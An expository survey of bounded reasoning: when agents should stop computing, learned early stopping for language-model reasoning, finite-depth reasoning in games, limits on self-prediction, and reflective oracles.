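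If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program runs a single procedure, the most accurate one that finishes in time. A single procedure is also best if every second of delay reduces utility by the same known amount. In both cases, the designer can fix the amount of computation in advance without making the program perform worse.

When the deadline is uncertain, however, running procedures in sequence can work better than running only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick procedure takes one second and reads 40% of addresses correctly, while a slow one takes five seconds and reads 80%. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. Alone, the quick procedure sorts 36% of letters correctly and the slow one sorts 40%. Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 52%, because the machine usually has some answer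 when the next letter arrives. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure at the most productive arrival rate, and irregular arrivals hardly affected it.

A designer who knows nothing about the deadlines can still do fairly well. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs the best procedure for a very short deadline, then for one twice as long, and so on. On a machine about four times faster, it does at least as well as a program tailored to the actual deadlines. Small errors in the design also cause only small losses. If each procedure is within two percentage points of the best possible and the designer's estimates of their accuracy are off by at most one point, the program loses at most four points. But this guarantee assumes that future letters resemble the ones in the designer's sample.

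### Stopping a language model's chain of thought

Language models often continue to reason after they have settled on an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) estimates how much of this reasoning is unnecessary by interrupting models at successive steps and making them answer. About half of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer. Early stopping could remove at most that half without changing any answers, and removing all of it would require hindsight, because it isn't clear during the reasoning whether the answer will change again.

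Training can teach a model to stop reasoning earlier. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) score each chain of thought by how much it raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. They then train the model on its best-scoring chains. They compared this method with STaR, which trains a model on any of its chains that reach the right answer. Across science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B used an average of 146 tokens with their method and 215 with STaR. Its accuracy, on a rescaled measure, was 63.5% with their method and 61.9% with STaR, a difference that could be due to chance. The models also learned to reason less on easier questions. For the smaller of the two models tested, chains were about half as long on questions it could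 answer without reasoning as on the rest.

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) interrupt recorded chains of reasoning at many points, ask for an answer each time, and find the point after which the answer never changes. They then train the model to end its reasoning from that point on, without penalizing token use. One chain reached an answer of 107 degrees, changed to 106 and later returned to 107, so they train the model to continue past the first 107. The method treats a persistently wrong answer the same way as a right one, because the rest of the chain would not have corrected it. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, average use fell from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy from 95.2% to 94.7%.

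BELT, a method from *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026), applies the value of computation more directly. It gives a correct answer a value of 1 and subtracts a penalty for each token. If the penalty is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. A small added network uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the current answer is correct, whether the final answer will be correct, whether a correct answer will appear at any later point, and whether the current answer will also be the final one. A simple rule then determines whether to stop, and only this rule needs adjusting if the penalty changes.

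Ni and colleagues also tried training the same network directly on the value of the answer minus a penalty for the tokens used. The network ended up either never stopping or always stopping, because a policy that is nearly certain of one choice gets almost no training signal to change it. BELT, which uses the predictions as an intermediate step, reduced token use by an average of 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think across five sets of mathematics problems, without losing accuracy.

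Both studies also tested a fixed cap. In the table, Qwen3-4B averages 3,115 tokens with a cap of 4,096, slightly more than with the learned stop. In the other two rows, the cap and the learned stop each save half the tokens.

| Accuracy | Full reasoning | Fixed cap | Learned stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 87.7% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, five sets | 66.7% | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, five sets | 78.6% | 65.8% | 79.0% |

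The caps lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points, while the learned stops lowered it by less than two and slightly raised it for OLMo-3. Stopping early can raise accuracy because further reasoning sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The models were small and the problems had definite answers, so the differences may not be the same for larger models or more open-ended work.

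Some evidence comes from agents that act over many steps. Ni and colleagues used the network they had trained on mathematics to control an OLMo-3 agent in two text-based games. In the game with simulated science tasks, the network removed 85% of the thinking without lowering the score. In the game with household tasks, thinking raised the agent's success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, and there was much less to remove. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar reduction in thinking in a simulated online shop, where one model succeeded about as often as with full thinking and another succeeded more often.

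A compromise is to set a different cap for each problem. In *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a second model rates each problem as easy, medium or hard, and its rating determines how many steps the main model may take. With a 14-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems, average use fell from 5,691 tokens to 3,831, and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.7%. The second model also points out errors along the way, so the limits may not account for the higher accuracy.

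### Choosing between a price and a cap

A cost-based stop works better than a fixed limit when problems need different amounts of thought and the agent can tell them apart. Suppose half of all problems take 1,000 tokens to solve and half take 5,000. An agent that recognises when it has finished solves them all, using 3,000 tokens on average, but an agent capped at 3,000 fails on every hard one. If the agent can't tell the problems apart and knows its deadline, as in the simplest version of the mail sorter, a fixed amount of computation is just as good. A fixed amount is better if estimating the value of another thought takes more computation than the estimate could save.

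The cap is much easier to verify from a log than a rule that weighs the benefit of further thinking against the computation it uses. A log may show that an agent following such a rule stopped after 1,700 tokens, but not whether the next hundred would have been worth generating. To check that, an auditor needs the penalty the rule puts on computation and the agent's estimates at the time. One version of BELT makes this partly possible because its stopping rule has only six adjustable numbers, though the predictions it relies on come from a network with 16 million. Settle builds the decision into the language model itself, so there is no separate rule to inspect.

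An auditor can also check results instead of individual decisions. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a user specifies an acceptable risk of error, and the system stops when the model is confident enough or gives up early if the problem looks unsolvable. The system kept to the specified risk in their experiments, and an auditor could test whether it does so on other problems with known answers. A token limit applies to any problem, but Ni and colleagues warn that meeting an accuracy target on one set of problems doesn't guarantee meeting it on another.

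That reliability covers only the length of the reasoning. The 4,096-token cap ensures that Qwen3-4B never reasons for longer, which makes its running time more predictable. But with the cap, about one in eight of its answers on MATH-500 is wrong, compared with one in twenty without it. To predict where the extra errors will fall, the model's owner would also need to know which problems require long reasoning.

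A designer can let the agent stop when further thought isn't worth the computation and also set a hard limit well above the usual stopping point. Hay and colleagues note that a meta-level decision process can include such a limit if the agent tracks how much computation it has used. Brown and colleagues tested Settle this way, with a cap of 16,384 tokens, and it used 2,904 on average. Most of the reduction in token use came from the learned stop. An auditor could confirm the cap from the log.

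## What finite depth does to choices in games

A travel assistant haggling over a hotel room has a harder problem than a mail sorter reading an address, because the hotel's booking agent may be trying to predict the assistant, while the address stays the same however long the sorter takes to read it. If the booking agent rejects any offer below the most it thinks the assistant would pay, the assistant needs to know the booking agent's estimate of that amount. The estimate depends on how the booking agent expects the assistant to bargain, so the assistant has to reason about its own reasoning as another agent sees it.

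For this, the assistant needs only a rough model of how an assistant like itself would bargain, but that imagined assistant also faces a booking agent trying to predict it, so the series continues. Game theorists study such series in simple games, where they can calculate how each further step changes the choice. Depth in these games means the order of a player's beliefs about others' beliefs, so the results apply mainly to a cap on that order.

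### Level-k reasoning

A level-k player assumes that its opponents reason k − 1 steps and chooses the best response to them, so level 1 responds to level 0, level 2 responds to level 1, and so on. Level-0 players are assumed not to think strategically and might, for example, choose at random or pick an obvious number. They may exist only as a level-1 player's idea of other people, but all the higher levels depend on how they are assumed to behave.

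In one well-known game, many players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose 50 on average, level 1 chooses 33.3, level 2 chooses 22.2, level 3 chooses 14.8, and level k chooses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The first step lowers the choice by 16.7 and the fourth by only 4.9. The choices approach 0 as k increases, and everyone choosing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only their own).

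In matching pennies, by contrast, a player's choice cycles as reasoning gets deeper. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. If level 0 shows heads in both roles, a level-1 matcher shows heads and a level-1 mismatcher shows tails. A level-2 matcher expects those tails and shows tails too. A level-3 matcher also shows tails, because a level-2 mismatcher shows tails to avoid the heads of a level-1 matcher. A level-4 matcher shows heads again, and the pattern repeats every four levels.

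| Level | Guessing game | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | heads | heads |
| 1 | 33.3 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 22.2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | 14.8 | tails | heads |
| 4 | 9.9 | heads | heads |
| 5 | 6.6 | heads | tails |

Suppose an observer knows that a player reasons at least five levels deep, but not exactly how many. In the guessing game, the player's number must lie between 0 and 6.6. In matching pennies, the player could show either side, because two extra levels always reverse the matcher's choice and one extra level reverses it half the time.

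With a cap, the observer knows only the maximum level, which is less useful than knowing the exact level. In the guessing game, a player with a cap of three may choose any of the numbers from 50 down to 14.8, so the cap excludes only the higher levels, whose choices are close together. In matching pennies, the same cap excludes neither heads nor tails. The observer can predict the player's choice only by knowing both the exact level and the level-0 behaviour. An opponent who knew both would win every time, so players have good reason to be unpredictable. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. No level in the table does this, but reflective oracles (an idealised device that lets agents model one another without a bottom level) make it possible.

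### When an extra level matters

The games differ in how much a player's best response changes when the player expects something different from others. In the guessing game, if the expected average rises by 3, the best response rises by 2, so each level shrinks any difference in the starting point. Moving level 0 from 50 to 80 raises the level-1 choice by 20 but the level-5 choice by less than 4. In matching pennies, a change in the expected coin always reverses the best response, so the difference never shrinks.

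Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, prove a related result for players who have beliefs of every order. Suppose a player's best response changes by at most b times as much as the player's beliefs about the others' actions, where b is less than 1. Beliefs above order k can then change the player's equilibrium action by at most bᵏ times a constant.

They illustrate this with two firms that each decide how much to produce. The price is θ minus the total output, where θ is an unknown level of demand, and production costs nothing. Each firm's best output is half its estimate of θ, minus half of what it expects the other to produce. The other firm's output depends on estimates in the same way, and substituting repeatedly gives

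q = E₁/2 − E₂/4 + E₃/8 − E₄/16 + …

Here E₁ is the firm's estimate of θ, E₂ is its estimate of the other firm's estimate, and so on. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the first seven orders determine the firm's output to within 1/128, so a cap at seven orders would make almost no difference.

The weights can also grow with the order. In another of their examples, each player tries to match an unknown quantity plus b times the other player's action, and the estimate of order k has a weight of bᵏ⁻¹. With b = 0.5, the tenth-order estimate counts 1/512 as much as the first. With b = 1.5, it counts 38 times as much, so a small mistake about a high-order estimate can make a prediction badly wrong.

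A b below 1 is enough to make high orders unimportant, but it isn't necessary. If the target in the guessing game is four-thirds of the average, each response amplifies the last, but everyone from level 3 upwards chooses 100 because the range ends there. The effect of deeper reasoning can depend as much on the players' starting choices as on the game. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) describes a coordination game in which reasoning changes nothing if the starting choices match. If they don't match, both players switch, then both switch back, and so on. Two friends who plan to meet in Porto but have different stations in mind would swap stations at every level.

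### How deeply people reason

The guessing game became a standard way to estimate people's depth of reasoning after Nagel (1995) ran it with groups of 15 to 18 people in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. After each of four rounds, the group saw all the numbers chosen, and the winner received 20 Deutschmarks, about $13.

When the target was two-thirds of the average, the first guesses of the 67 players averaged 36.73. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium. Nearly half of the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or above. Many of the remaining guesses fell between levels, so the theory is only a rough description of what people did. The best guess was about 25, close to level 2, so a player who had reasoned to the equilibrium would have lost to people who stopped after two steps.

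Guesses fell quickly in later rounds. The median was between 28 and 35 in the first round, depending on the group, and between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Nagel found little sign that players were reasoning more deeply. The most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, was still two steps, which accounted for 48% of guesses in the fourth round. The share at three steps did rise, from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth. Nagel suggests that players adjusted in whichever direction would have worked better the round before, which fits 73% of the changes in the games where guesses fell.

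A cap of two levels would therefore do little to limit where repeated play ends up, because it applies to each round separately and each round starts from the previous round's average. If the first average is 36.7, players who always go two steps below the last average would choose 16.3, then 7.3, then 3.2.

### Depth that depends on the stakes and the opponent

The people in Nagel's results who didn't go beyond level 2 may have been unable to, may have thought another step wasn't worth the effort, or may have expected everyone else to stop early. Alaoui and Penta separate these explanations. In their model, as in the myopic version of the cost–benefit stopping rule, a player keeps reasoning until the cost of the next step exceeds its value. The value depends on the payoffs, and the cost depends on the player's ability and the kind of game. Alaoui and Penta call the stopping point the player's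 cognitive bound. They claim only that people's depth of reasoning varies as if they made this calculation, not that they actually make it.

The level a player uses also depends on the opponent. A player who can reason up to level 5 will use level 2 if they expect the opponent to use level 1, and will use level 5 only against an opponent who seems able to reach level 4. A cap on an agent's depth may therefore have no effect for a long time, until the agent meets a more sophisticated opponent.

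Higher stakes can also increase depth abruptly in this model. A player may notice the pattern after a few hard steps and find the rest easy. A small increase in the payoffs may then be enough to get the player past the last hard step and to the end of the series.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students in Barcelona. In their game, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 more, and if the numbers are equal, both get 10 more. Someone who ignores strategy names 20, a level 1 player names 19, a level 2 player names 18, and so on down to 11, where the series stops.

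An earlier version of the game had no bonus for a tie, so the best response to 11 was 20 and the series of best responses repeated. Alaoui and Penta added the bonus to stop this. Without it, deeper reasoning could have led to either higher or lower numbers, so no result could have counted against their prediction that higher stakes lead players to choose lower numbers.

Each student received a label meant to suggest a level of sophistication. Half were labelled by subject, as humanities or as maths and sciences, and the other half by a high or low score on a logic test. Each student played against people with the same label and people with the other one, with no feedback between games. In some games, the bonus for naming one less than the opponent was 80 tokens instead of 20.

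| Average number chosen | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths or high score, same label | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Maths or high score, other label | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Humanities or low score, same label | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low score, other label | 16.8 | 15.6 |

Everyone chose lower numbers when the bonus was higher. Students with the maths or high-score label also chose slightly higher numbers against the other group, as the model predicts if they expected those opponents to reason less deeply. The evidence for this difference is weaker. Their average rose further, to 18.0, when they played against a number that a humanities or low-scoring student had picked for a game with another student with that label. Students with the humanities or low-score label chose the lowest numbers overall, so anyone inferring depth from the numbers alone would have judged them the deeper reasoners.

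A higher bonus might lead players to name lower numbers without thinking any harder. Suppose a player believes that 25% of opponents name 19, 30% name 18 and 20% name 17. With a bonus of 20, naming 18 brings 26 tokens on average and naming 17 brings 25. With a bonus of 80, the averages are 41 and 43, so the player switches to 17 even though their beliefs haven't changed. A player may also expect the opponent to think harder when the stakes rise.

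Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, designed experiments to separate a player's own understanding from beliefs about the opponent's incentives. They found that the cognitive bound limited a large fraction of people in some conditions, and that a significant fraction took the opponent's incentives into account. They conclude that neither cognitive limits nor beliefs alone explain level-k behaviour. General reasoning ability may not explain it either. Acikgoz, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game*, found that financial professionals chose lower numbers than students did, despite similar scores on a cognitive reflection test.

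### When very high orders decide the outcome

Few people go beyond level 3, but ignoring the higher orders can completely change the outcome, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, give a version with simple numbers.

Two players each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets θ, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4. A lone attacker gets θ − 1, and a player who holds back gets 0. Attacking always loses when θ is −0.4. When θ is 0.4, attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks too.

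Only player 1 sees θ. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

If player 2 has received nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4 and player 1 is holding back, so player 2 holds back too. If player 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply, there is a two-thirds chance that the message got lost and a one-third chance that the reply did. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to hold back with a probability of at least two-thirds. Attacking would earn player 1 at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, so player 1 holds back as well. The same argument applies to player 2 after one message, to player 1 after one confirmation, and so on, so neither player attacks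 even after a hundred messages.

By that stage, both players know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on through many orders. If the knowledge continued through every order, attacking together would be an equilibrium. It is not one because a possibility that both players have ruled out still appears far up the chain of what each thinks the other thinks.

Replacing −0.4 with 1.2 reverses the outcome. At 1.2, attacking is the better choice even for a player who attacks alone, so player 1 attacks. Player 2 then attacks after receiving nothing, player 1 attacks after getting no reply, and repeating this reasoning shows that both players attack however many messages they exchange. After a hundred messages, the players in the two versions have the same beliefs about θ through a great many orders, but they attack in this version and not in the other.

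An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that no reasonable belief about the other players could justify. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that for each of a player's rationalizable actions, some change to the player's beliefs, almost all of it above order k, makes that action the only rationalizable one. This holds for any k, as long as every action would be clearly best under some possible payoffs. An observer who knows the player's beliefs through a thousand orders therefore still can't rule out any of the rationalizable actions.

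This is compatible with the result about shrinking responses, because when b is below 1 and each belief has a single best response, only one action is rationalizable. High-order beliefs therefore can't affect which rationalizable action is chosen.

The theorem also depends on what counts as a small change. In both versions of the message game, θ had only a one in two chance of being 0.4 before anyone learned anything, which is very different from 0.4 being certain from the start. Researchers who require those starting probabilities to be close get a different result. In this example, they can still find a nearby game in which everyone holds back, but not one in which everyone attacks. Weinstein and Yildiz defend their standard for situations where nobody observed such a starting point and an analyst knows only the players' present beliefs.

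### What replaces the missing orders

A player with finite depth can't carry the argument in the message game through every order, so very high orders don't affect their choice. In level-k reasoning, the choice depends instead on what level-0 players, who don't reason, are assumed to do. Suppose they always attack, and θ is either 0.4 or −0.4. A level-1 player then attacks once their computer has sent or received one message, and a level-k player attacks after k messages. With enough messages, players with a cap can attack together, which players with unlimited depth never do. But if level-0 players never attack, nobody attacks at any level.

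Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, instead gives a player of finite depth no beliefs at the missing orders, so the player has only a coarse picture of the opponent. Suppose Ann and Bob are each judging whether demand is high or low. One possible Bob thinks that demand is high and that Ann agrees, while another thinks that demand is high and that Ann thinks it is low. If Ann has limited depth, she treats these two Bobs as the same. She can judge how likely Bob is to think that demand is high, but she has no belief about what he thinks she believes. Giving each possibility an even chance would be different, because that would already be a belief of the missing order.

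Players of finite depth in Kets's model can still have some beliefs of every order. If Ann and Bob are looking each other in the eye, each believes that they have eye contact, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Ann doesn't have to work through these beliefs one by one, because eye contact guarantees all of them. A public announcement has the same effect. Kets proves that a player of finite depth can form a belief about a high-order matter exactly when that matter is equivalent to one of sufficiently low order. Level-k models don't allow such beliefs. A travel assistant with a low cap on the orders it may consider could still rely on a price that the hotel posts publicly, but it couldn't follow a long private exchange of hints about what each side thinks the other has guessed.

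Leaving the higher orders of belief blank makes choices less sensitive to remote beliefs, but it doesn't determine what the players will do. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets 2018), a depth-1 player thinks the opponent could do anything. Suppose θ in the attack game is now either 2 or −1, and this player considers both about equally likely. Attacking makes sense if the player expects the opponent to attack, and holding back makes sense otherwise. Both actions remain reasonable if the player's estimate changes a little. A depth-2 player with a similar estimate who expects to face a depth-1 opponent also has two reasonable actions, and the same argument applies at each greater depth.

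Finite depth can affect even players whose own depth is unlimited. Heifetz and Kets consider players who believe that everyone has unlimited depth, believe that the others believe it, and so on for many orders of belief, but not all. That small gap is enough for several actions to remain reasonable under every sufficiently small change in beliefs, contrary to the result of Weinstein and Yildiz. A later paper, *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté*, extends this to cases where finite depth is only an "extremely remote rumor". Capping one agent's depth could therefore affect how uncapped agents play, even if they only suspect that someone suspects the cap exists.

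For the class of games that Heifetz and Kets identify, every equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by deviating survives small changes in beliefs. Such a game may have several of these equilibria, such as everyone attacking and everyone holding back. An observer can't tell from the depth of the players' reasoning which one they will follow, and needs other evidence, such as a custom or a record of past play.

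## Why an agent cannot fully predict itself

In the games above, an agent tries to predict someone else, but predicting itself could also be useful. If the travel assistant knew in the morning which hotel it would choose that evening, it could hold the room early. If it could foresee a mistake, it could warn its owner. But some agents cannot predict themselves, however long they think, even though they have information about themselves that others have to guess.

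### The diagonal argument

Suppose someone writes a program, P, that predicts agents. P receives a full description of an agent and its situation, always finishes, and correctly states whether the agent will book a certain hotel. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Build an agent, D, that contains a copy of P and a full description of D.
2. D runs P on that description.
3. If P predicts that D will book, D doesn't book. If P predicts that D won't book, D books.
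4. Whatever P predicts about D is therefore wrong.

So no program can predict every agent. The first step is possible because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own code, even though a description that contains itself seems to need infinite space. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself.

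The argument is "diagonal" because one can picture a table with every agent down the side and every agent's description along the top. D reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each agent meets its own description. In the 1930s Alan Turing used the same method to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. (Löb's theorem sets a related limit on what an agent can prove about its own reasoning.)

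D's defiance can be rational. If both players in matching pennies could predict each other perfectly, each would have a good reason to defy the other's prediction. Their choices, which otherwise cycle from one level of reasoning to the next, would then contradict those predictions.

The argument shows only that each predictor gets some agent wrong, not that agents in general are unpredictable. Someone who knows how D works can predict it by running P and reversing the answer, although another agent could then defeat that method. Other agents are easy to predict. An assistant that always books the cheapest room near the station can be predicted from a list of prices, and P is always right about an agent that does whatever P predicts.

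In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies Turing's proof to any "decider" that a computer could simulate, which on his assumptions includes people. Any method of prediction must fail on some decisions, and no general method can identify those decisions in advance. If the predictor is allowed to be wrong sometimes, every method still fails some of the time, but better methods can fail less often.

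### What it costs to foresee a decision

Turing's proof sets no time limit on programs, so it might matter little for agents that have to act by a deadline. Lloyd therefore also considers agents limited to T steps, where T can grow with the length of the agent's description and of the question. Failing to answer within T steps counts as "no". Anyone can predict such an agent by running a copy until the limit, but this leaves open whether there is a quicker way.

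Lloyd adapts a 1965 proof by Hartmanis and Stearns to show that no method can predict every agent's decisions faster than the agent makes them. Suppose a method could predict each agent within that agent's own time limit. Someone could then build an agent that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. Reversing the prediction takes almost no time, so this agent still decides within its limit, yet the method predicts it wrongly. Any method that is right about all such agents must therefore sometimes take longer than the agent takes to decide. The same problem applies to an agent that tries to foresee its own decisions, and Lloyd concludes that simulating itself is less efficient than simply deciding.

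That conclusion is broader than the proof, which implies only that a fully general method is slow for some decisions. A particular decision can have a shortcut, as with Lloyd's lunches. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant, where he would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. The proof is also in terms of steps, not seconds, so an observer with a faster computer could simulate an agent and have the answer first.

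### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers think that "deliberation crowds out prediction," meaning that while an agent is choosing between options, it can't rationally assign probabilities to which one it will choose, even with unlimited computing power. The 2019 note *Does deliberation limit prediction?* distinguishes this thesis from the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information. The thesis restricts only the agent's own probabilities, not those of observers.

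The strongest argument for the thesis is about betting, and *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) gives a careful version of it. Suppose the travel assistant prefers the morning train to the afternoon train but hasn't chosen. Someone offers it a bet that pays €10 if it books the morning train and nothing otherwise. The assistant can buy the bet and then book the train it prefers anyway, so it can accept any price up to €10. Paying €10 for a €10 prize corresponds to a probability of 1. If betting prices measure probabilities, the assistant is already certain that it will book the morning train.

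But then the afternoon train isn't a serious possibility, and the assistant has no choice to make. The same would happen in every decision, so a theory of rational choice could never rule out an option that the agent considered open. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has such probabilities. He accepts that an agent could hold them without contradiction if it kept them separate from its bets, but he considers them useless for deliberation.

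The argument is weakest where it infers probabilities from prices. The assistant's willingness to pay €10 shows that it controls which train it books, but little about what it expected before the offer. Rabinowicz makes a similar objection in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). He grants that bets can't measure a probability when the offer affects the outcome, but concludes only that probabilities and betting prices are less closely connected than Levi assumes.

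In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek raises a harder problem for Levi. If an agent can't have a probability for its own choice, it can't have one for other events linked to that choice either. Suppose the assistant knows that the traveller's sister will come along if and only if it books Porto. The two events must then have the same probability, so if the assistant can't have a probability for booking Porto, it can't have one for the sister coming. Yet it may need that probability to decide whether to reserve a second museum ticket. The agent would also lack a probability for the choice of anyone it expects to choose as it does, such as a twin facing the same decision.

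Hájek allows that defenders of the thesis can accept all this. But they would also have to accept that a probability the agent held at noon disappears when the agent starts deliberating and returns when the agent finishes, even though the agent learned nothing at either moment. This conflicts with the standard rule that probabilities should change only in response to evidence.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of the dispute is about terminology. If a probability is by definition a disposition to bet, as in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's model, an agent cannot have probabilities about its present choice, because a bet on that choice only adds a prize to one option. But if the agent carries a phone that keeps probabilities for all the agent's actions, and those count as the agent's own, then it does have probabilities about its present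 choice.

Liu and Price find agreement on a principle from the philosopher James Joyce, that a deliberating agent is allowed to ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. For example, the travel assistant may see from its log that it chose the morning train on nine trips out of ten. It can reasonably use that figure to estimate when the traveller will need a taxi, but the figure isn't a reason to prefer the morning train.

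### Reflective oracles

The diagonal argument shows that any yes-or-no prediction D can consult will be wrong, but a probability can still be correct. If D books half the time, reversing its behaviour still leaves it booking half the time. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this to describe agents that can predict one another and themselves. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs can't.

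A program can ask a reflective oracle whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. M can be any program, including one that flips coins or consults the same oracle, even about itself. If M always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

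Let D output 1 if it books and 0 if it doesn't. D asks the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, D books with probability 1 − x. There are three cases:

- If x is above 0.5, D books less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no. That would make x equal to 0, which is a contradiction.
- If x is below 0.5, D books more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes. That would make x equal to 1, which is also a contradiction.
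- If x is 0.5, D books exactly half the time. The probability equals p, so a random answer is allowed and nothing is inconsistent.

The oracle therefore has to answer at random only at the value of p where D could contradict a definite answer. At other values its answers about D are definite, such as always yes at p = 0.4 and always no at p = 0.6. By trying different values of p, D can learn its probability of booking as precisely as it likes, but not whether it will book this time.

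A complete oracle has to handle infinitely many questions at once, and its answers depend on each other because the programs it is asked about can also query it. To show that consistent answers exist, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a list of the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question and each program's probability of outputting 1. If a given list is assumed to be accurate, the rules determine which lists are allowed. A reflective oracle corresponds to a fixed point, which is a list that is allowed when that same list is assumed to be accurate.

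A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists. One of the theorem's conditions is that any mixture of two permitted lists is also permitted. This condition fails if the oracle can only answer yes or no with certainty, because D's answers would jump between yes and no. Allowing random answers fills in the values between them.

An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose one hotel is worth 0.8 to the agent and another 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks whether that probability is more than one half. If the oracle answers yes, the first hotel is better. The method works even if the hotels' values depend on what other agents with the same oracle will do.

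Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the oracle supplies the randomness that the equilibrium requires. They also prove that every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, an observer would need to know which oracle the agents share to predict which equilibrium they will play.

### Levels that predict only the levels below

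A finite hierarchy avoids the paradox more simply. Agents at level 0 make no predictions about other agents, and agents at each higher level can predict only those at lower levels, much as in level-k reasoning. No agent can ask about itself, so every question has a definite answer and nothing has to be random.

The disadvantage is that agents at the same level can't predict each other. If two level-3 assistants haggle over a room, each has to wrongly assume the other reasons at a lower level. Giving them more computing power doesn't help. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine with an oracle for Turing's halting problem can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict another machine with the same oracle.

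*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same difficulty for an idealised method of learning from data. The method considers many possible sources for the data and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. If the sources are programs with an ordinary oracle, none of those programs can compute the best predictor for them. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also allows new sources, whose best predictor it cannot compute. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class of sources that it predicts.

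If a designer caps the hierarchy at level 3, no agent in it can predict the level-3 agents, which are the most capable. To predict them, the designer would need a predictor outside the hierarchy.

### What later work found

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that get as close as one likes to the right values, but it never indicates how close they are. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that, as a result, a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle has an approximation that one can stop at any time. AIXI is a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. A capped agent of this kind would always have an answer ready, but nobody could tell how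 far off it was. The paper also considers the underlying model's assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to players who learn about one another. Such a player can fail to learn an opponent's strategy if it starts by giving that strategy zero probability. The paper constructs a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Players who start with suitable beliefs over this set eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game they know. If they don't know the game, they can still do so by exploring more.

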